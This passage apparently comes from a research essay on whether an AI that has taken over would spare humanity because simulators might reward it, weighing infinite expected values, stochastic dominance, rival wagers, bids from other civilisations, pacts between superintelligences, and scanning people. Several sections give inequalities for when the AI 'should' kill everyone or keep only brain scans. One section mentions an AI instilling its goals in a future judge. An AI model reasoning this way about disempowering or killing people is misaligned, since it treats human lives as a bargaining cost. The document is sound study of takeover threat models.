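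The theorem assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc admits may be its most questionable assumption. He compares it to caring about your perception of your family and friends rather than about them. The theorem does not strictly apply to a paperclip maximiser, which wants paperclips to exist rather than just to perceive them. De Blanc thinks the argument may extend to some other kinds of utility function. If it extends to the paperclip maximiser's, every policy has infinite expected value, because the number of paperclips can't fall below zero, and sparing humanity and killing it are tied again.

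An AI might hope to break this tie by considering only the difference between the two actions under each hypothesis. The following example shows why that can fail. Number the hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give hypothesis *n* a probability of 1 in 2^*n*. Under the odd-numbered hypotheses, sparing humanity is better by 2^*n*/*n* planets, and under the even-numbered ones killing is better by the same formula. Each hypothesis then contributes 1/*n* to the total, and the signs alternate:

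1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + …

In this order the sum approaches 0.69, so sparing humanity is better by about 0.69 of a planet. Now suppose the AI considers eight hypotheses that favour killing after each one that favours sparing:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/6 − 1/8 − 1/10 − 1/12 − 1/14 − 1/16 + 1/3 − …

Every hypothesis still appears once, with the same probability and payoff, but the sum now approaches −0.35, so killing is better. Other orders could give any total. These numbers come from the Pasadena game, which decision theorists use as an example of a gamble with no defined expected value. De Blanc's sums are worse, because their terms don't shrink towards zero, so no order gives a finite total.

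### Comparing chances instead of averages

Some rules for choosing don't need an expected value. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) defends one based on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Under this rule, an agent must never take a dominated option but may take any other. If sparing humanity gave the AI ten more planets than killing humanity would in every possible world, sparing would dominate killing even if both had undefined expected values.

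Stochastic dominance seems too weak to guide most decisions. A guaranteed planet gives a better chance of getting at least one planet, while an even chance of three gives a better chance of getting at least two, so neither option dominates. Tarsney's main result is that dominance can guide more decisions when the agent cares about the total value in the world and is very unsure how much there is already, which he calls background uncertainty.

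Suppose the amount of value elsewhere is as likely to be above the AI's best guess as below it, and the chance of an error of at least a given size falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every ten planets added to that size. If the AI takes one planet for certain, it has a 50 per cent chance that the total will be at least one planet above its guess. If it takes an even chance of three planets, it has about a 52 per cent chance. The gamble also gives it a better chance of reaching any other total, so the AI has to take it.

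Long shots are harder to justify this way. With the same background uncertainty, if the gamble had less than about a 9.5 per cent chance of winning, it could not dominate the certain planet however large the prize, because it would make the AI more likely to end up with a very low total. Tarsney concludes that people usually have to maximise expected value in ordinary choices, but may refuse a tiny chance of an astronomical prize.

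Nobody appears to have applied this rule to the simulator deal. The wager on escape assumed a 10 per cent chance that merciful simulators exist. With the same figures, sparing humanity would dominate if the AI had no rival wagers and its background uncertainty fell off over a scale of whole universes instead of tens of planets. This changes if the AI also has a proportional rival wager with one chance in 10^20 of winning an enormous prize, because sparing people lowers the chance of winning that prize by 10^-28. Sparing them still gives the AI a better chance of reaching most ordinary totals, but killing them gives it a better chance of reaching an astronomical one. Neither option dominates, so the rule permits both.

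An AI that is unsure enough about the size of reality does not have this freedom. If its background uncertainty fell off only over a scale of about 10^22 universes or more, it would have to kill people for a large enough rival prize, though the exact figure depends on the shape of the uncertainty. An AI that cared only about its own possessions would have much less background uncertainty, so more of its choices would be left open.

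### What an AI might do without a defined answer

No accepted theory predicts what an AI would do if its expected values were infinite or undefined. Bartha, Chen and Rubio, and Tarsney disagree about how a rational agent ought to choose, and an AI might not follow any of their answers.

The AI might freeze, like Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't choose between two equally good piles of hay. People might survive if the AI froze before it had done much damage, but not because of the deal, since a frozen AI would never make the binding promise. If it had already released factories that ran by themselves, they might keep running after it froze.

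The deal would have the best chance of working if the AI fell back on ordinary goals. Most of the language models that Huang and colleagues tested did something like this with the St Petersburg game. If the AI set aside every wager it couldn't evaluate and counted only the resources it could reasonably expect to get, it would again compare the simulators' payment with a small loss of galaxies. But it would have to treat the deal as an ordinary prospect. If it set aside everything that involved simulations, it would have no reason to spare anyone.

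The AI or its developers could also repair the calculation. De Blanc's possible changes include a smaller set of hypotheses, a utility function that no program could compute, and a ceiling on utility, which he suggests may be the simplest. A ceiling would help the deal only if it was low enough. Restricting the hypotheses could help or harm humanity, depending on whether the remaining ones included the merciful simulators. Developers could choose a repair with these effects in mind before the AI took over. An AI repairing itself would have to judge the change by its existing goals, and if those goals gave every policy an undefined value, it would have no basis for choosing a repair or deciding whether to make one.

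Lastly, the AI might follow whichever hypothesis it considered first. A program that goes through a list of options and switches only when it finds a higher value will keep the first option if all the values are infinite. It will also keep the first if they are all undefined, because in standard computer arithmetic no number counts as greater than an undefined one. If an AI added up its hypotheses one at a time until it ran out of time, its choice would also depend on their order. An AI trained on human writing might well think of the simulator deal early, since people have published several versions of it, and might never consider a maker who rewards killing. But Dyson published his scheme for endless life decades before anyone proposed the deal, so an AI could just as easily start there.

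## When sparing humans is part of the winning wager

The largest reward an AI that has taken over could win might be the one simulators offer for sparing humans. Matolcsi thinks most of the value people could hope for in a simulation would come from a tiny slice of the simulators' universe, which may be vastly bigger than ours, or even infinite. An AI could reason the same way about itself, in which case killing people would mean giving up its best wager.

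### Raising the reward until it beats the rival

A proportional rival wager with a prize of 10^30 universes and a one in 10^20 chance of success is worth 10 billion universes on average. Sparing humanity lowers that chance by one part in 100 million, as before, so the AI loses 100 universes on average. Greenblatt's deal gives it only a millionth of a universe in return, so the wager easily crowds out the deal.

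Now suppose the simulators live in a much larger universe and give the AI one part in 100,000 of it. If the AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that such simulators are watching, sparing people is better when their universe is more than 100 million times as large as its own. Ten per cent is a lot of confidence in a universe of that size. But even if the AI gives these simulators only one chance in 10^20, the same as the rival, a universe 10^27 times as large as its own is enough. The reward is then 10^22 universes the size of its own, a hundred-millionth of the rival's prize.

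The reward can be so much smaller because killing people would forfeit all of it, whereas sparing them costs the AI only a small part of its chance at the rival. If *q* is the chance of receiving a reward of *R* universes, and the rival has a chance *p* of paying *V* universes, the AI should spare people when

*q* × *R* > 10^-8 × *p* × *V*

This ignores the lost galaxies, which hardly matter at these stakes. The AI can always imagine a larger *R* as easily as a larger *V*, so the result depends on how fast *q* and *p* shrink as the prizes grow, which nobody knows. If both prizes are infinite, the AI compares its chances of winning each, as it does with rewarders who want opposite things.

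Simulators in a larger universe might not give up the same share of it, because someone who wants to save a planet may offer a few planets for it however much else they own. Matolcsi expected rich successors to readily give up a hundred-millionth of their resources, but Wei Dai doubted this. He pointed out that extra money matters less to people today as they get richer, partly because they run out of good ways to spend it. Utilitarians spending resources on what they ultimately value would not run out of good uses, so they would feel the loss of a hundred-millionth much more than we would.

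Matolcsi's plan to simulate some Earths in unusually small universes is meant to make the larger reward believable. To make human success more believable too, he would simulate some civilisations even less organised than ours. An AI that had taken over from careless people would then suspect that more careful people had won elsewhere.

In a later exchange with Greenblatt, Matolcsi described the small universes as part of a chain of rescues. Each civilisation spends resources to save people in smaller universes, hoping that a civilisation in a larger one will do the same for it. This works while nobody knows how large universes can be, because everyone can believe there is a larger one. Once they find out, those in the largest universe would gain nothing by helping and would do so only out of charity. Matolcsi admitted he did not know what to make of the case where universe sizes have no limit.

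Greenblatt doubted that this would get us rescued. He expects the right theory of infinite worlds to give each place some measure, and anyone offering a deal to have to offer more for places with more measure. If a universe is 10^27 times as large as ours but has 10^27 times less measure, its inhabitants can offer an AI here no more than people in a universe like ours could. The larger reward therefore persuades an AI that treats measure as a probability and counts every planet equally, but not one that divides each universe's measure among the places inside it.

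### Other bidders for the same AI

If a richer universe can make the offer for mercy larger, it can also make other offers larger. Soares held that the humans' offer has to beat every other offer the AI can foresee, and he did not expect most of these to come from simulators. In his example, an AI that wants staples, in another branch of reality, offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser here will turn its last planet into staples. The staple AI's branch has more measure than the one in which humans survived.

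That trade would seldom make sense. If both AIs value all planets equally and agree about measure, the staple maker gives up more than it gets. It would need some special advantage, such as planets that are better for making paperclips than staples. Such trades would make sparing humanity a bigger sacrifice, because the AI could otherwise trade the galaxies it gives up. But on Greenblatt's figures, the AI receives 100 galaxies for each one it loses, so it would refuse only if other traders offered more than 100 for one.

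A reader of the proposal asked Matolcsi why a paperclip maximiser that had won elsewhere would not use the same scheme to get more paperclips made here. He answered that he and many others would give a whole galaxy to save one Earth, while an AI that values all planets equally would give at most one planet for it. Some AIs may care about one particular place as much as people do, but he thinks few already have anything in our universe they want to protect. He therefore expects humans to be hard to outbid for the Earth. He accepts that AIs might make other bargains, such as making objects that work as both paperclips and corkscrews, but these would not affect the offer for the Earth.

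A commenter called TsviBT suggested some bidders who do have a connection with the Earth. In other histories, the descendants of crows, whales or elephants might have built a friendly AI, and they might offer resources to protect their relatives here. They might also have more to offer than we do. TsviBT imagined that, in histories starting from the Triassic period, ancient relatives of crocodiles build a friendly AI in 20 per cent, while humans evolve in 5 per cent and build one in only 0.01 per cent. The crocodiles' successors would then control 2,000 times as many worlds as ours would. An AI that realised this might consider only what the dominant group wanted.

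Matolcsi did not expect clever descendants of crows to care much about today's crows, just as people don't care much more about baboons than about hippos. He also argued that these descendants would lack a motive that some humans would have. Some of the humans who might one day run simulations will remember fearing that an AI would kill their families and wishing for a promise that could stop it, whereas crows 50 million years ago did not worry about losing the world to primates.

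This is a reasonable answer, and crows' descendants might not be a danger to us. An AI could accept both their deal to protect crows and the humans' deal to protect people, though it might then stop people from harming crows. People would be in danger if a bidder wanted the Earth without them, or wanted them for something else. Greenblatt mentioned aliens who would give up a huge fraction of their resources to perform rituals on the original members of a civilisation. He was sceptical that such aliens would win the bidding, but they are an exception to Matolcsi's claim that nobody else wants us in particular.

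Matolcsi concedes that an AI might think of so many possible simulators, with so many different aims, that a successful humanity would no longer stand out among them. The AI might then ignore them all or obey whichever seemed most likely. He thinks this is improbable because he doubts that many other explanations of our world are as likely as a simulation run by a successful humanity. If the rewards are equal and the AI follows the more likely simulators, people's special interest in the Earth is some reason to think that those simulators want humans alive.

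### AIs that are easy to sway

Greenblatt's objection concerns an AI that will give up nearly everything to please whoever might be simulating it. Such an AI would attract everyone who can run simulations, and their competition would push up the price of its resources to about what they were worth. Humans could then not get the whole world from it cheaply, although Matolcsi had once hoped they could. But Greenblatt noted that they could still trade with whoever got the resources. A buyer with no special interest in the Earth might sell it for slightly more than the value of an ordinary planet, if the people on it were still alive by then.

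Several parties might try this. In *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (2026), Redwood Research discusses AIs that act to get whatever reward someone will give them. People or other AIs might commit to simulating such an AI to influence its decisions. Its developers could also promise to reward it in the real world, long afterward, once a superintelligence had judged its actions. That promise wouldn't depend on the AI believing it was in a simulation, but Redwood Research warns that it might tempt the AI to instill its own goals in the future judge.

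Another commenter, Lao Mein, argued that an AI open to the simulator deal is also vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, and that others would exploit and destroy it before it could take over anything. Greenblatt maintained that the proposal doesn't rely on mugging, since the AI gains resources on average by accepting it. He is right about a deal that offers a fairly likely reward for a small sacrifice. But simulators who raise the reward to 10^22 universes at odds of one in 10^20 are making the same kind of offer as the mugger.

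### The AI's simulations of its own youth

Lucius Bushnaq calculated how many simulations without rewards for mercy an AI that had won would need to run to reassure its younger self. Suppose humans win with probability *p* and then run *s* simulations. If the AI wins instead, it needs only about *s* × *p*/*p*′ simulations to lower the probability the young AI assigns to being in a human simulation to *p*′. If humans have one chance in 1,000 of winning and would run a million simulations, the AI needs only about 100,000 to lower that probability to 1 per cent, because it is much more likely to win.

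The extra simulations also make the young AI less likely to be in base reality, the only place where it would give up anything real by sparing people. In this example, it is still about 1,000 times as likely to be in a human simulation as in base reality. If it gets the same result in the AI's simulations whether or not it kills people, it has no reason to change its decision because of them.

As Matolcsi replied, the winning AI would therefore have to offer its simulated younger selves a larger reward for killing people than humanity offers for sparing them. This would be especially difficult for a paperclip maximiser. If it gave a younger self a galaxy to turn into paperclips, that would add no paperclips, because it would have turned the galaxy into paperclips anyway. The younger self would therefore gain nothing by its own standards.

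An AI that wants only to survive could use far fewer resources to reward its younger selves. It might conquer the universe, simulate its early life many times and let every copy live for ever. Matolcsi admits that he does not know how to reason about this plan, but he argues that such an AI would still do well to spare humanity, because that takes few resources and improves its chance of surviving if humans are running the simulation. The older AI could remove this incentive by letting only the copies that killed people survive, but it would hardly bother to do so for one more planet.

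Bushnaq himself doubted that either side would bother with a contest of simulations. He thought the outcome should match ordinary bargaining. If Alice would almost certainly beat Bob in a fight over a pie, Bob can negotiate for a share roughly proportional to his small chance of winning. Humanity's share might keep people alive for a billion years, or only a year or an hour. Greenblatt replied that a hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources should be enough to prevent it from killing everyone. He guessed that evolved species control about half of all resources and that many of them would give up a moderate amount to rescue others. He therefore expected the share to be large enough even if evolved species controlled only a thousandth of all resources.

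### A pact between superintelligences

The bidders might do better by combining than by competing. *The Hour I First Believed*, a half-joking essay published on April Fools' Day, describes how two superintelligences could avoid a war by merging. If one wants paperclips, the other wants thumbtacks, and the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning, both rewrite themselves as a single AI that values paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The essay suggests that superintelligences in different universes could do the same by predicting one another, until nearly all of them had joined one pact to pursue an average of their values.

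The pact would have several reasons to protect weak civilisations, one being that kind species built some of its members. A weak civilisation may also later build a superintelligence that joins the pact, and treating that civilisation well beforehand can win the superintelligence's cooperation. Finally, the members might agree to give the weak more influence than their strength alone would give them, since each member could have turned out weak itself.

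Protecting the weak would not require much kindness. Suppose a thousandth of the influence in the pact belongs to members who would each give up a ten-thousandth of a universe to save a civilisation like ours. The pact as a whole would give up 10^-7 of a universe, ten times what is needed to spare us. But it would let us die if it were also pursuing a proportional rival wager worth more than nine universes on average. Merging makes this more likely, because one fanatical member could make the whole pact fanatical, just as one unbounded theory can make an AI fanatical when it is unsure of its values.

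The pact might also form too late. Most of the sacrifice in sparing people comes early, when, as Greenblatt observed, an AI can't yet predict distant superintelligences well. Those superintelligences would know this, so they would have little reason to reward what it did then. He thought a clear commitment by humanity in advance might solve the problem, as long as aliens or people in other branches made similar commitments.

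### Keeping people in case they turn out to be useful

An AI that is unsure which wager is best has a reason to wait, even if nobody makes it an offer, because killing people is irreversible. Living people are evidence about what human simulators would want and what a civilisation like ours would have done if it had won. The AI could also sell them to aliens. In the discussion of Matolcsi's proposal, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research pointed out that the AI could wait until it could run powerful simulations, find out whether the trade was real, and kill everyone then if it was not.

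This would save the AI from permanently giving up the Earth's share of sunlight. But as Shlegeris acknowledged, the AI would still bear the early burden of keeping people alive. Greenblatt replied that this burden would be much smaller if the AI killed everyone and scanned their brains. Scans would also weaken the argument from irreversibility, since the AI might later be able to use them to rebuild the people.

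The choice between living people and scans doesn't depend on how large the prize is. Suppose there is a chance *h* that winning it will require people or a good substitute, and a chance *g* that scans won't be good enough. Let *r* be the added risk of losing power if people stay alive. With a proportional wager, and ignoring any payment from simulators, the AI should keep living people when

*h* × *g* > *r* + 10^-8

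If *h* is one in 1,000 and *g* is one in 100, the AI should accept an added risk of almost one in 100,000. If it is more confident in its scans, so that *g* is only one in a million, it should kill people even if they are no danger to it. An AI that had just taken over might be unable to scan eight billion brains, which would give it more reason to wait. But it might need only a few thousand scans to learn about humans, and people would be most dangerous to it in that early period.

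### Who would survive, and in what form

Matolcsi would still give an AI two planets if it found it necessary to kill everyone physically but saved their minds and ran them in a virtual world. He would first need assurance from advisers far wiser than us that the copies had experiences like those of living people. He would not give more than two planets, because he wants people to remain physically alive. Greenblatt thinks that running the copies decently would take far less than 10^-25 of a universe, which is less than a hundredth of one star.

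| What the AI keeps | What it gives up | Payment Matolcsi suggested | Value to the AI without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free people on Earth | About 10^-8 of a universe for a year's delay | Ten planets, less a deduction for deaths | Evidence about a whole society |
| A small free population | Less, if they can live away from its factories | Two planets | Evidence about living people |
| Minds running on computers | Far below 10^-25 of a universe | At most two planets | Something to study or sell |
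| Stored scans that nobody runs | Less still | None | Something to study or sell |

These payments could lead an AI with a rival wager to keep only copies of people. Suppose simulators pay Greenblatt's millionth of a universe for leaving people free and a fifth of that for running copies of their minds, the same ratio as ten planets to two. If a proportional rival is worth less than 79 universes on average, the AI does best by leaving people free. Above that, it gains more by scanning them and using the Earth. It would keep running the copies until the rival was worth about 2 × 10^18 universes, whereas a deal that paid only for free people would fail at 99. This assumes that scanning everyone takes no time and adds no risk.

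Simulators could refuse to reward an AI for keeping copies of people's minds, but on these figures that would save the lives only of people whose AI had a rival wager worth between 79 and 99 universes. If the rival wager were worth more, the AI would kill people either way, and without a reward for copies it would gain nothing from the simulators by keeping their minds. A larger reward for keeping people alive would help more, as long as the rival wager wasn't worth too much.

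TsviBT questioned why anyone would trade with an AI for copies of people. A successful civilisation could simulate many possible worlds, find people who were about to die, and let them go on living in its own universe. If the civilisation thinks this saves those people, it needs nothing from the AI, except perhaps that their deaths be painless. A deal to spare living people therefore depends on a civilisation that doesn't think a copy somewhere else is just as good.

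Soares thinks that if anyone does make a deal to save humanity, it will probably be a coalition of kind aliens rather than other humans. He isn't confident that they would know what to ask for. They might give each person complete freedom and a supply of wishes, and he thinks many people would not survive that.
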